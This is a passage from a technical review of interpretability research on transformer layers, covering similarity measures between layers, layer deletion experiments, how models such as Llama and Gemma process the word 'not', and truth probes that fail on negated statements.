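Cosine similarity compares an item's vector at one layer with its vector at another. It is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Its results can differ completely from those of the other measures, as the table shows for two ways the eight statements might change between layers 10 and 20.

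| Measure | Topic and polarity differences trade sizes | Every vector rotates by 90° |
|---|---|---|
| NMI | 0 | 1 |
| ARI | −0.17 | 1 |
| Overlap of three nearest neighbours | 0.33 | 1 |
| CKA (simplest estimator) | 0.22 | 1 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.60 | 0 |

If the representations only rotate between layers 10 and 20, the statements keep exactly the same groups and neighbours, but a probe trained at layer 10 would fail at layer 20. A truth direction (a direction that separates true from false statements) can also rotate between layers in this way.

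Trajectory curvature treats the hidden states of one text as a path through the layers. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, define it as the angle between one layer's step and the next:

$$\kappa^{(l)} = \arccos\left(\frac{v^{(l)}\cdot v^{(l+1)}}{\lVert v^{(l)}\rVert\,\lVert v^{(l+1)}\rVert}\right), \qquad v^{(l)} = h^{(l)} - h^{(l-1)}$$

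A straight path has a curvature of 0, and a right-angled turn has one of 1.57 radians.

Differences in vector length can distort any measure based on distance. Two vectors that point the same way but have lengths 10 and 100 are 90 apart, while two vectors of length 10 at right angles are only about 14 apart. K-means would tend to separate the long vectors from the short ones, whatever the texts meant. Length can also dominate a projection, a plot that keeps only the few directions along which the vectors vary most, as it did in one of Lee's projections of Gemma 3. The simplest fix is to scale every vector to length 1 first, but this discards any information in the length. A grouping that disappears after rescaling probably depends on length.

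### Where regrouping happens

*Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (Shrestha et al., 2025) uses normalized mutual information (NMI) to explain why some layers matter more than others for mathematics. The researchers first disabled one layer at a time in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and three retrained versions of each. On two sets of maths problems, disabling layer 23 of 28 in Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 of 32 in Llama, cut accuracy by 60 to 80%. The same layers mattered in nearly all the versions. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the largest drop from disabling one layer was only 10 to 30%.

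The NMI analysis used one long prompt made of 14 maths problems and their solutions. K-means sorted the prompt's tokens into 50 groups at every layer, and NMI measured how closely each grouping matched the one after the first layer. The NMI began high and fell sharply between layers 20 and 25 in Qwen and between layers 13 and 18 in Llama, the ranges that contain the critical layers. For a prompt of 20 trivia questions with answers, the NMI barely fell.

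Nepal and colleagues suggest that early layers group tokens by type, such as numbers or operators, and that the critical layers mix the types because solving a problem requires relating them. They call this analysis exploratory, and it uses only one prompt per task. They also suggest that the trivia line may be flat because trivia text has fewer token types to mix. If so, the drop could reflect the symbols in the maths prompt more than reasoning. Running the same prompt with the solutions shuffled among the problems would help distinguish these explanations. The number of groups seems less of a concern, since the trends were similar with 10 to 70 groups.

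Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, used far more texts and grouped whole prompts instead of tokens. They took 9,181 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from MMLU, a standard exam benchmark, and recorded the hidden state at the final prompt token. Their clustering algorithm determines the number of groups from the data. It estimates how densely the hidden states are packed around each point, treats every peak as a possible group, and merges two peaks when the dip between them is too shallow to be statistically reliable.

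They then computed the ARI between these groups and the 57 subjects. For Llama-3-8B, the ARI was below 0.27 when the prompt contained only the question, and reached 0.82 when five solved examples came first. Agreement peaked at layer 3 or 4 of 32, where 75 of 77 groups drew more than 80% of their members from one subject. Llama-3-70B reached 0.72 and Mistral-7B reached 0.63.

The early peak may be partly due to shared wording. MMLU supplies only five example questions per subject, so the five-example prompts within a subject probably all contained the same five questions in varying order. Wording alone would less easily explain the finding that groups for related subjects lay near each other.

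The structure in Llama-3-8B changed abruptly around layer 17 of 32. With solved examples in the prompt, the number of groups fell from 60–70 to 10–20. When Doimo and colleagues instead trained the model further on exam questions (fine-tuning), the later layers grouped the prompts by answer letter. Late-layer groups at the final prompt token may therefore reflect the answer the model is about to give, just as a probe's score there may.

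The objects to be grouped can also be the layers. Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues (2026), in *StructLens*, link each token in a text to the earlier token with the closest hidden state, which produces one tree of links per layer. They compare two layers by counting the links that differ between their trees, and then sort the layers so that similar ones share a group. For one MMLU question, with three groups, the layers formed consecutive blocks: 0 to 3, 4 to 17 and 18 to 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, and 0 to 7, 8 to 20 and 21 to 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. (Layer 0 is the embedding.)

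Consecutive blocks are to be expected. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers will usually be similar, and a clustering algorithm will divide even a gradual change into blocks. The logit lens gives better evidence of a real boundary. It began to favour the letters A to D at layer 18 in Llama and layer 22 in Qwen, close to where the last block starts.

Sakajo and colleagues used the ARI to check whether different questions led to the same blocks, and their choice of three groups affected the result. For Llama with three groups, the average ARI was 0.91 on English questions and 0.93 on Chinese ones. With two groups, it was 0.99 on English questions but only 0.48 on Chinese ones, so testing only two groups on Chinese text would have suggested that the blocks depend heavily on the question.

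Neither these three studies nor Pandey and colleagues compare contradictory with consistent text. Pandey and colleagues come closest, because they compare sentences in which context gives the same word different meanings. They tested 15 pairs, such as "river bank" and "savings bank", in GPT-2 Small (12 layers), TinyLlama-1.1B (22) and Qwen2.5-1.5B (28). The distance between the two representations grew about fivefold from the first layer to the last, compared with 1.1-fold for pairs without an ambiguous word. They report that the separation began at 21 to 23% of the depth in all three models.

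That depth needs confirmation because the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The text places the start of separation in GPT-2 at about layer 5 of 12 (42%). It reports a 5.6-fold increase for that model, but the caption of the accompanying graph gives 6.5-fold and attributes it to "mock data". Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) report a more secure result on word meaning in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They trained linear probes to tell whether a word had the same sense in two sentences, and accuracy rose through the early layers and peaked near the middle. This supports a gradual separation, but not a fixed starting depth.

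Pandey and colleagues also found higher curvature for reasoning prompts (0.71 to 0.83 radians) than for small changes of wording (0.27 to 0.31), and suggest that curvature increases with the difficulty of the computation. A contradictory text might therefore have a more curved path than a consistent one. But the reasoning prompts also differed from the others in wording and format, so testing this would require matched families of contradictory and consistent texts, like those that probes need.

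Their usual method, averaging over all tokens, would also make a contradiction harder to see, because the tokens before the conflicting word have identical hidden states in both texts and shrink the average difference. Comparing only the last token of each text would avoid this.

Abnar and colleagues suggest another useful design. They kept the layer fixed and changed how many earlier sentences the model received, then measured how much the similarities between words changed. Someone could do the same with a paragraph before and after adding a sentence that contradicts it, provided that they also tried a consistent sentence of the same length. (This is stability under a change of input. Some work on truth directions means something else again, stability under changed definitions of truth.)

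### Removing and swapping layers

The measures so far describe hidden states without changing the model. Removing or swapping a layer tests whether the output depends on it. Lad and colleagues did both to every layer of four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. This had little effect except at the first layer and, in some models, the last. Without retraining, the models kept 72 to 95% of their original top predictions for the next word.

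The residual stream may partly explain this robustness. Removing a layer leaves out one term of a long sum, though it also changes the input to every later layer. Swapping two neighbouring layers keeps both terms but computes each from a slightly different input, and swaps did less harm than removals. The first layer is an exception to this robustness. Lad and colleagues argue that it extends the embedding, so removing it gives the later layers vectors unlike any they received in training.

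Whether two layers count as interchangeable depends on the test, as Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, shows. A replacement test copies one layer's weights into another's place, which shows whether the first can do the second's job. An interchange test swaps the two, which shows whether their order matters. Garcia scored each test by how far the model's next-word probabilities moved, used the scores to choose layers to delete, and measured the rise in perplexity. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words that the model is choosing between, so lower is better.)

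Deleting three of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers raised perplexity by 10.2% when Garcia chose them by interchange scores and by 48.1% when he chose them by replacement scores. The layers behind the 10.2% figure all came from one cluster of similar layers. When Garcia spread the deletions out, perplexity rose by 15.3%, still far below 48.1%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two tests led to similar increases (40.3% and 39.1%), although interchange scores selected layers 24 to 26 and replacement scores selected layers 9 to 11. Garcia is an independent researcher and the comparison covers few models, but the results show that which layers count as redundant depends on the test, even within one model.

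High similarity between hidden states doesn't guarantee that a layer is safe to delete. When Garcia used CKA to choose three layers to delete from Qwen3-8B, perplexity rose by 24.3%. Two layers can have similar outputs overall but differ in a small component that later layers depend on.

The test material matters at least as much. Sakajo and colleagues removed four of the 32 layers from the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. When they used cosine similarity to choose the layers, they removed 24 to 27. Accuracy on MMLU fell only from 68.4 to 66.8%, but on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it fell from 70.4 to 43.0%. When they used CKA, they removed layers 24 to 26 and 31. Accuracy was then 66.9% on MMLU but 5.8% on GSM8K.

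A layer that can be removed with little effect on perplexity for ordinary text might still be necessary for handling contradictions, because perplexity averages over thousands of words, and predicting most of them doesn't require noticing that two sentences conflict. To find out, researchers would have to remove the layer and test the model on matched contradictory and consistent prompts.

### What early, middle and late layers do

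Lad and colleagues draw on their own results and earlier research to hypothesize that models process text in four stages. In the first, attention concentrates on nearby tokens and joins the pieces of a word or name. In the second, the model builds up features of the text's meaning. A probe's accuracy on word sense rises during this stage, but the logit lens still shows no clear prediction for the next word. The third stage begins around the middle of the network, where MLP units that promote particular words become common and the prediction starts to narrow. In the last stage, other units suppress unsuitable words. The stages overlap, and their boundaries are approximate.

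Pandey and colleagues divide the layers differently. They found that hidden states changed direction quickly in the first quarter of the layers, slowly in the middle half, and somewhat faster in the last quarter. But placing a boundary at the same fraction of the depth in every model doesn't fit the larger models well. In the table, both Llama models have 32 layers and Qwen2.5-7B has 28.

| Change | Llama (3 or 3.1) 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
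|---|---|---|
| Groups of tokens in a maths prompt depart from those at the first layer (Nepal and colleagues) | 13 to 18 | 20 to 25 |
| Last block of similar layers begins (Sakajo and colleagues) | 18 | 21 |
| Logit lens begins to favour an answer letter (Sakajo and colleagues) | 18 | 22 |
| Number of groups of exam questions drops (Doimo and colleagues) | about 17 | not tested |

The measures agree fairly well within each model, even though they use different texts and number the layers slightly differently. The change comes a little past the middle of Llama but about three quarters of the way through Qwen. So layer 16 of 32 in Llama and layer 14 of 28 in Qwen, though both halfway up, may well be at different points in the computation.

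This could matter for comparing results on contradictions. Zhao and colleagues trained a probe to detect conflicts with memory. In Llama3-8B, it worked best at layer 14 of 32, a few layers before the change that Doimo and colleagues found in the same model. If conflict is easiest to detect just before a model starts choosing its answer, the best layer in Qwen2.5-7B should be around 16 or 17 of 28. If the best layer is instead at the same relative depth in both models, it should be around layer 12.

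## How the word "not" is carried and combined across layers

To answer "What is not the capital of Spain?", a model has to use attention to carry information about the word "not" to the final prompt token, and its later layers have to turn that information into a preference for "Paris" or "Lisbon" over "Madrid". Zhou and colleagues traced this process in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, traced it in four other models, mainly Gemma 3 12B. The two studies largely agree on the route that "not" takes through the layers, but they disagree on what the model does with it at the end and on why the answer is so often wrong.

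### Responding to "not" and getting it right

Each of Zhou and colleagues' 648 pairs of prompts (162 questions in four wordings) comes with one answer that fits the negated prompt and one that fits the affirmative prompt, such as "dog" and "frog" for "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". With $\ell_-$ for a word's logit after the negated prompt and $\ell_+$ for its logit after the affirmative one, a model is accurate on the negated prompt if

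$$\ell_-(\text{dog}) - \ell_-(\text{frog}) > 0$$

and it is sensitive to the negation if

$$\ell_-(\text{dog}) - \ell_-(\text{frog}) > \ell_+(\text{dog}) - \ell_+(\text{frog})$$

Suppose "frog" leads by 5 after the affirmative prompt and by 1 after the negated one. "Not" has then made "dog" about 55 times more likely relative to "frog" ($e^4 \approx 55$), so the model is sensitive, but "frog" still wins. This happens often:

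| Model | Accuracy on negated prompts | Sensitivity | Accuracy with later attention disabled | Disabled from layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 |
| OLMo-2 | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 |
| Gemma-2 | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 |
| Qwen3 | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 |

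The models probably aren't guessing, even though their accuracy is near 50%. Copies of OLMo-2 saved during training show that its accuracy on negated prompts plunged early and then partly recovered, which fits a bias towards the affirmative answer better than random choice. The result also doesn't depend much on using "dog" as the right answer. When Zhou and colleagues averaged the logits of several right answers and several wrong ones, accuracy rose only to between 53 and 64%.

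Yoon and colleagues had models write free-form answers to questions with and without a negation. They inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six factual, logical and visual benchmarks, and kept 105,048 pairs after checking the wording. For questions a model had answered correctly without the negation, they counted how often it gave the same answer with the negation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did so in 71% of cases and Gemma 3 27B in 37%. Recent commercial models also often repeated their answers, with rates of 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the answer changed, it was of the right type (a city for a city, a colour for a colour) in 87 to 98% of cases.

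Some of the repetition may occur because the questions are odd. A person might also take "What is never the capital of India?" for a slip and say "New Delhi". Odd wording can't be the whole explanation, because models also fail on Zhou and colleagues' prompts, which are in ordinary English.

### From "not" to the final prompt token

Zhou and colleagues investigated at which layer attention brings "not" to "amphibian" in Llama-3.1-8B. They looked for the single direction that best separated negated from affirmative prompts at the last token of the negated phrase, then tested at each layer how well a hidden state's position along that direction identified held-out negated prompts. By layer 4 of 32, it almost always identified them correctly.

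Attention in early layers can easily carry "not" to "amphibian" in "not an amphibian", since the words are so close together. Finding "not" at that position shows that attention has moved the word, but not that the model has combined it with "amphibian". Adding the same "not" vector to every phrase can't by itself make the model predict mammals after "not an amphibian" and solids after "not a gas", so later layers must combine "not" with the noun.

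To find them, Zhou and colleagues used a method they call attention sinking. In the chosen layers, the final prompt token can attend only to itself and to the first token, a start marker with no content. The attention blocks can then no longer bring in information from "not" or "amphibian", but the MLPs still work normally. On average, the final token already places 64 to 80% of its attention on these two positions, so the method should disturb the model less than setting the attention output to zero would.

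Disabling a small window of layers in Llama-3.1-8B sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts when the window was around layer 14 of 32, raised it above normal around layer 17, and hardly changed it for much later layers. Activation patching gave a similar result around layer 14, where replacing the attention outputs with those from the affirmative prompt often switched the model to the wrong answer. So attention around layer 14 supplies something the model needs for negation, while attention around layer 17 interferes with it.

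Yoon and colleagues followed the route more closely in Gemma 3 12B, which has 48 layers. (They count from 0.) They divided the prompt into groups of tokens: the negation, the words that set the type of answer ("the capital of"), the word that identifies the answer ("Spain"), and the final prompt token. For each pair of groups, they replaced only the part of the attention output that one group sends to the other, in four layers at a time, with the same part from the paired prompt. They measured the effect on the gap $g = \log P(\text{Paris}) - \log P(\text{Madrid})$:

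$$\text{shift} = \frac{g_{\text{negated}} - g_{\text{patched}}}{g_{\text{negated}} - g_{\text{original}}}$$

A shift of 0% means that the patch did nothing, and 100% means that it put the gap back where it was without "not".

| Path | Layers with the largest effect | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| "not" to "the capital of" | 8–11 of 48 | 15.1% |
| "the capital of" to the final prompt token | 22–25 of 48 | 21.9% |
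| "Spain" to the final prompt token | 28–31 of 48 | 15.6% |
| "not" directly to the final prompt token | small throughout | 1.3% at most |

The words after "not" therefore seem to pick up the negation early, and the final token seems to get it from them about halfway through the network. Each row of the table comes from a separate experiment, so the table doesn't prove that these steps form a single chain. But the steps match what Zhou and colleagues found in Llama, and the final token receives the information at a similar depth (layer 14 of 32 is 44% of the way through, and layers 22 to 25 of 48 are 46 to 52%).

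Further patching showed that the effect from "Spain" comes instead from a change in how much the final token attends to that word. The vector at "Spain" contributes much the same information with or without "not".

### A shared direction for negation

What reaches the final token could already be a specific alternative such as "Paris", or it could be a general signal that later layers still have to act on. Yoon and colleagues tested this by subtracting the original prompt's hidden state from the negated prompt's, at the final token, and averaging the difference over many pairs:

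$$d^{\ell} = \text{mean}\left(h^{\ell}_{\text{negated}} - h^{\ell}_{\text{original}}\right)$$

At layer 22 of 48 in Gemma 3 12B, "not" moves the hidden state in nearly the same direction whatever the question. The differences in hidden state for "Madrid", "blue" and "football" had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 to the mean. If the signal were a specific answer, these differences would point in different directions.

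They then removed the direction by replacing $h^{\ell}$ with $h^{\ell} - \beta d^{\ell}$ at the final prompt token, using questions where the model had avoided its original answer. With $\beta = 1$ at layer 24, the model returned to the original answer in 41.8% of cases, compared with 4.6% when they ran the same prompts unchanged. The highest rate they report is 48.6%. Removing the direction also pushed the outputs of later attention and MLP blocks back towards those for the ordinary question. But the model kept its new answer more than half the time, so one direction at one token can't fully account for negation in this model.

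The result depends heavily on the layer and the model. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing the direction at layer 24 of 32 barely changed the rate of original answers (19.6% before, 19.7% after), presumably because the blocks before it had already acted on the signal. The effect on the gap was largest at layer 13, next to the layer 14 that Zhou and colleagues identified by a different method in the base version of the model. In Qwen3.5-9B, the rate of original answers rose from 1.1% to only 11.6%.

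Translation experiments give independent evidence for such a direction. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) computed the same kind of average difference from 150 pairs of sentences such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". While the model translated a sentence, they added the direction to insert a negation or subtracted it to remove one. In Gemma 3 12B, working from English, adding the direction produced a fluent translation with the opposite polarity in 99% of cases, and subtracting it did so in 95%. The rates in Llama-3.1-8B were 95% and 91%. Random directions typically had no effect.

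A direction computed from English sentences also worked on Vietnamese, French and Chinese ones. Across six models, its success rates were 48 to 100% for inserting negation and 77 to 99% for removing it. French puts "ne" and "pas" on either side of the verb and Vietnamese puts a single particle before it, so the direction can't just encode the English word. A single sparse autoencoder feature did nearly as well in some models. The one for Llama-3.1-8B was in layer 13 of 32, the same layer again.

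These rates are far higher than Yoon and colleagues' 42%, but the experiments differ. Nguyen and colleagues changed every token of the source sentence, at two to six times the natural strength. A translation model also only has to reproduce the polarity of the source sentence, without having to come up with a different city.

### Building "not Y" or weakening Y

Zhou and colleagues consider two ways a model could complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". In suppression, the model first raises the scores of animals in general and then lowers those of amphibians. In construction, it builds a representation of "not an amphibian" that directly raises the scores of suitable animals. They conclude that models use both mechanisms, but mainly construction.

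Their evidence comes from applying the logit lens to the output of each attention block from layer 10 to layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, at the final token of every negated prompt. They listed the ten words that each output favoured most. The lists included "solid" after "not a gas", "America" after "not in Asia", and "inland" after "not located near the ocean". Another language model marked which words related to "not Y", and it found at least one such word in at least one layer for more than 80% of prompts. The same procedure, applied to the lowest-scoring words, found words related to Y itself, such as "European" after "not in Europe", for more than 30% of prompts.

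Both counts peak at layer 14, where disabling attention does the most damage, so they are very unlikely to be noise. The comparison between 80% and 30% is less reliable. Far more words relate to "not in Asia" than to "in Asia", which gives the annotator more chances to find one among up to 90 candidates. The annotator's instructions were also generous, with a worked example that accepts "Remaining" as evidence of "not biodegradable". The paper doesn't report how often the procedure would find "not Y" words after affirmative prompts. Construction clearly occurs, but its lead over suppression may be smaller than the measured gap.

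MLPs then seem to turn the general idea into particular answers. After "not in Asia", a sparse autoencoder feature in a later MLP promoted "England", "London", "USA" and "Paris". The MLPs that mattered most were in roughly layers 17 to 25. Zhou and colleagues inspected about 20 prompts by hand and found interpretable features like this for 8 of them, so the evidence for this step comes from only a few examples.

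Yoon and colleagues ranked the attention heads in Gemma 3 12B by how much "not" changed their attention at the final token. They ranked MLP units by an estimate of how much each unit's change favoured the new answer over the old one, calculated as its change in activation multiplied by the gradient of the gap. Resetting the top five heads and top 256 units to their values from the ordinary question moved the gap 35.2% of the way back towards "Madrid", compared with 2.2% for random heads and units.

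They assign these parts three roles:

- **Retrieving the original answer.** In the ordinary question, some heads attend to "Spain" and favour "Madrid". After "not", they attend to it less.
- **Keeping the type of answer.** Other heads attend more to "the capital of" after "not", and favour words of the right type without settling on one.
- **Favouring a candidate.** The MLP units push up particular answers of that type, such as "Paris". They tend to favour similar candidates within a type, even when the original answer is different.

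To check that these parts act on the shared direction, they removed the direction at layer 24 and then restored the selected heads and units to the values they normally have after "not". On 612 factual questions, the share of original answers fell from 56.6% to 17.4%. Most of the direction's effect therefore passes through these parts.

The roles are less distinct than their labels imply. Head 8 in layer 25 supports the answer type, but when Yoon and colleagues removed it, the original answer, "Madrid", became about four times more likely, so the head must also have been suppressing that answer. When they doubled the changes in the 256 units that supposedly promote an alternative, the log-probability of the alternative fell by 1.1 while that of the original answer fell by 8.3, so at that strength the units work by suppression. Head 13 in layer 31 is the clearest example of weakened retrieval,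 but it has little effect by itself. Restoring what it normally takes from "Spain" shifted the gap by only 0.8%.

### Why the original answer survives

Zhou and colleagues attribute errors on negated prompts to other attention heads. They call these shortcut heads, because the heads seem to favour words that commonly occur with "amphibian" whether or not the prompt contains "not". Disabling all attention in Llama-3.1-8B from layer 17 onwards raised its accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%, and all five other models also improved.

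Stopping the model early with the logit lens helped Llama much less, reaching at most 53.6%. The logit lens skips the later MLPs as well as the later attention, so the difference suggests that the later MLPs still help the model process negation, while the attention blocks between them undo that processing.

The best layer to disable attention from is 17 in Llama-3.1-8B and 23 in Qwen2.5-7B. Each is within one layer of where Sakajo and colleagues saw the logit lens begin to favour an answer letter. The shortcut may operate just as the model selects an answer, but two models are too few to establish that.

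Shortcut heads don't explain every failure. With the later attention disabled, Llama still gets about a third of the negated prompts wrong, compared with 5% of the affirmative ones. Either earlier layers contain shortcuts too, or the process that handles negation is often too weak even without competition.

Yoon and colleagues argue that models fail because the negation signal is too weak. Models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it to begin with, although the strength of this pattern varied from model to model. One might expect the opposite, since high confidence in "Madrid" should make it clearer which answer to avoid. In successful cases, the attention of head 13 in layer 31 to "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6%, while in failures it fell from 38.1% to 17.2%. The difference remained among questions that the model got right with one form of negation and wrong with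 another, so question difficulty alone doesn't explain it.

Doubling the changes in the 256 MLP units repaired many failures. On questions where Gemma 3 12B had repeated itself every time, it reduced repetition to 58.6%. Blocking what five retrieval heads take from "Spain" reduced repetition only to 94.9%, and doing both reduced it to 57.6%, so these five heads contribute little to the repair.

Stronger retrieval does not seem to explain why a confident answer survives a correction. If it did, the retrieval heads should support the answer more in failures than in successes, but Yoon and colleagues found no sign of this in any of four models. In Gemma 3 4B, the support was weaker in failures. Models are more likely to repeat an answer they were confident in, and strengthening the correction reduces this repetition, but nobody has yet shown what causes the extra pull towards the original answer.

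A second cause is that models have default answers to negated questions, and sometimes the default is the answer they should avoid. If a model tends to say "Paris" whenever it has to name a city that isn't something, it is likely to get "What is not the capital of France?" wrong. Answers changed less often in such cases in 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark that Yoon and colleagues could compare.

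They also used the idea of a weak correction to train the model. Take the logits for the ordinary question and for the negated one, and extend the change between them by a factor $\beta$:

$$\tilde{\ell} = \ell_{\text{original}} + \beta\,(\ell_{\text{negated}} - \ell_{\text{original}})$$

Suppose "Madrid" has a logit of 12 and "Paris" 8 for the ordinary question, and that adding "not" changes these to 11 and 9, so "Madrid" still leads. Multiplying these changes by $\beta = 4$ gives 8 and 12, and "Paris" now leads by as much as "Madrid" originally did. Training uses the smallest $\beta$ that reverses the lead by the same margin, up to a limit of 20, and teaches the model to produce the resulting logits. A more confident original answer therefore needs a larger correction.

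After training on one benchmark, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 96.6% of cases on that benchmark (up from 58.1%) and 85.0% on the other five (up from 46.9%). Nearly all the new answers were of the right type. Two other training methods, which penalized the original answer or taught the model to prefer another answer over it, achieved similar or higher rates, but only 43 to 58% of their new answers were of the right type on both sets of questions. This is decent evidence that the model's small response to "not" already favors sensible alternatives, and that its main shortcoming is that it is too weak.

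### A smaller model

GPT-2 Small has only 12 layers, which makes it a useful check on whether negation always depends on the middle of the network. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, built 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences and scored each pair by how much the negation lowers the probability of a target word $t$:

$$\text{NES} = \log P(t \mid \text{affirmative}) - \log P(t \mid \text{negated})$$

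For sentences about ability ("can jump", "cannot jump"), replacing attention outputs in the negated sentence with those from the affirmative one changed the score most for heads in layers 4 to 6, around the same relative depth as in Llama and Gemma.

It is much less clear what those heads do. In Al Mofael and colleagues' scoring, a positive score means that the target became less likely after "not", which is surely what should happen to "France" after "Paris is not the capital of". But they count a positive score as a failure, and so report that GPT-2 fails on 100% of sentences about capitals. If a positive score is read as a success instead, GPT-2 responded to the negation in all of those sentences, much as the larger models did on Zhou and colleagues' measure of sensitivity.

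The interventions are hard to interpret for the same reason. Disabling the heads raised the score, so the heads had been supporting the target word in spite of "not", as shortcut heads would. Yet inserting their outputs from the affirmative sentence raised the score further, although it should have made the target more likely. On an outside set of 360 pairs, disabling the heads lowered the score slightly, from 0.762 to 0.755. The study supports the view that negation is processed in the middle layers, but not a particular mechanism.

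### Do the two accounts conflict?

The main accounts seem to conflict. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that mostly constructs the meaning of "not Y", while Yoon and colleagues describe one that retrieves the original answer less and defaults to an answer of the right type that it already tends to give.

Much of the difference probably comes from the prompts. "Not a gas" leaves two familiar states of matter, and "not near the ocean" has a ready opposite in "inland", so a model can construct an alternative. "Not the capital of Spain" has no opposite, and almost any city except Madrid is a correct answer, so a model can succeed by weakening "Madrid" and outputting the most likely other city. The Spain prompt also involves retrieving a specific fact, whereas "An animal that is an amphibian is a" has many good answers.

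The task makes a large difference in other work too. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) gave models a statement such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and asked whether the claim "John visited PlaceA" was true, false or undetermined. The model must combine the polarities of the two sentences. If an affirmative sentence counts as +1 and a negated one as −1, the claim is true when the product is +1 and false when it is −1, provided both sentences describe the same event. Qwen3-8B was almost always right, even with two unrelated statements added. It never had to name an alternative, so most of the errors found in the other two studies could not occur.

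The studies also used different kinds of models. Zhou and colleagues used base models, which have only learned to predict text, while Yoon and colleagues used models further trained to follow instructions. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that this further training fixed base models' poor answers about whether negated statements are true. It doesn't fix everything, though, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the highest rate of repetition of all.

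An experiment that keeps the type of answer fixed and varies what the prompt rules out would largely settle the question. For example, it could compare "A country that is not in Asia is" with "A country that is not in Europe is". If a model constructs "not Y", it should promote different countries for the two prompts, even before it lowers the excluded ones. If it relies on a default answer, it should promote the same country for both, and fail when that country is on the excluded continent. Zhou and colleagues' published examples mostly change the type of answer along with the excluded property, so they don't separate these possibilities.

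The explanations of failure may also overlap more than they seem to. A head that keeps attending to "Spain" and favouring "Madrid" after "not" could be classed as either a shortcut head or a retrieval head that didn't weaken enough. Both papers studied versions of Llama-3.1-8B, so someone could check whether the heads near layer 17 that hurt performance on Zhou and colleagues' prompts are the same ones that keep retrieving the original answer in Yoon and colleagues' questions.

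The papers also disagree about whether models handle negation as people do. Zhou and colleagues cite neuroscience work that says people explicitly construct a negated meaning, and they see something similar in their models. Yoon and colleagues cite accounts in which people first represent the negated idea and then use it to work out what to exclude. They conclude that models differ from people because models only suppress that idea. Neither group tested people. Both cite Zuanazzi and colleagues (2024), who concluded from brain recordings that negation "mitigates rather than inverts" the representation of an adjective. That sounds closer to weakening a meaning than to building an opposite one, so I wouldn't use the human comparison to decide between the two accounts.

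## How a statement and its negation are arranged by truth

Researchers can compare how a model represents contradictory statements, such as "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and "Madrid is not the capital of Spain", by giving it each statement in a separate prompt and recording the hidden states. Since 2023, researchers have found a direction in the middle layers of several models along which true statements lie towards one end and false ones towards the other, with or without "not". They have also found a second direction whose true and false ends swap when the statement contains "not", and this second direction misled the early probes.

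### Probes that fail on negated statements

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on hidden states to separate true from false statements about animals, cities and other topics. The classifiers also did well on topics they had not trained on, but the statements contained almost no negations. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt them for LLaMA-30b, a 60-layer model, and tested them on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". (These classifiers were small neural networks, so they were more flexible than a linear probe.)

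| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after training with some negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 of 60 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 of 60 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 60 of 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score 50%. A classifier that ignored "not" would give each statement and its negation the same label, so it would be right on only about 19% of the negated ones. The scores in the third column lie between these two values, so the classifiers seem to have relied heavily on something that "not" doesn't reverse.

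Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the classifiers had learned some feature that merely correlates with truth in the training data. The last column is their strongest evidence, because those classifiers had trained on the affirmative version of every test statement and on 550 negated statements about companies. But the training set also contained about 16,000 affirmative statements. Negations made up only about 3% of it, so a classifier could get nearly all of its training examples right without learning how to treat "not".

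After this failure, the same researchers proposed coherence as a general requirement. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) argues that a pattern in the hidden states counts as belief-like only to the extent that it is coherent, and that a probe that accepts both a statement and its negation is not coherent.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied the problem with simpler statements and three sizes of LLaMA-2. Most of their statements followed templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and they made negated copies of some sets by inserting "not". To decide where to read the hidden states, they patched activations between prompts that contained "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and "The city of Toronto is in Canada". Besides the city name and the end of the prompt, the hidden states that most affected the model's choice between "TRUE" and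 "FALSE" were at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it.

They then plotted those hidden states along the few directions in which they vary most. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, which has 40 layers, the step from false to true pointed in opposite directions for affirmative and negated statements about cities. At layer 12 the two steps were roughly at right angles, and in later layers they pointed the same way.

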